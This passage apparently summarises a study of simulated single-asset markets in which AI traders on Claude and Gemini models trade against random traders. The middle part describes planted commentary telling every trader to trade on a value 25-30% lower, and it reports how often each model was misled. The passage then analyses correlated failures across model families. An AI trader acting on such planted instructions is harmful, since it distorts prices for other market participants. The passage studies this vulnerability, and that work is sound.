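Ross and colleagues then simulated markets in a single asset, each running for 100 rounds. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. AI traders saw a noisy estimate of that value, and the other traders bought and sold at random. The AI traders in each market all ran on the same model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini model.

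The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With only AI traders, the average gap was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively whenever the price was wrong. These populations of identical traders improved the market because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

In the next version, every trader received eight comments each round claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower one. If the true value has just jumped to 120 while the price is still 100, a trader that believes the comments thinks the asset is worth only about 92 to 96, so it sells when it should buy. With only AI traders, the gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Gemini's orders pushed the price in the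 right direction 68% of the time, Haiku's 54% and Sonnet's 42%, compared with 100% for all three when the commentary was harmless.

The most capable of the three models did worst, which fits the paper's title, but three models are weak evidence. The comments also contained an instruction, so Sonnet may simply have been better at following instructions.

Ross and colleagues didn't test a mixture of models, but they worked out in theory how much it would help. They divide a trader's unexplained behaviour into a part shared with its model family, a part shared with all traders because they see the same information, and a part of its own. Suppose these contribute 40, 20 and 40 units of variance. The correlation between two traders is the variance they share divided by the total, so it is 0.6 within a family and 0.2 between families. If false news raises the part that all traders share from 20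 units to 200, the correlations become 0.86 and 0.71. Mixing families therefore helps much less when false news spreads, which is when differences between traders matter most.

This theory assumes that the parts belonging to different families are unrelated and that false news affects every family equally. The first assumption seems to conflict with the finding that capable models from different developers trade similarly. The second doesn't match the simulations, where the comments misled Sonnet more than Gemini. Replacing half the traders in a Sonnet market with Gemini traders might well have helped, if only because Gemini made fewer mistakes.

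The markets included random traders, which knew nothing about the asset but were unaffected by the false news because they didn't read the commentary. The gap between price and value rose steeply with the share of AI traders, so replacing some of them with random traders brought prices closer to value.
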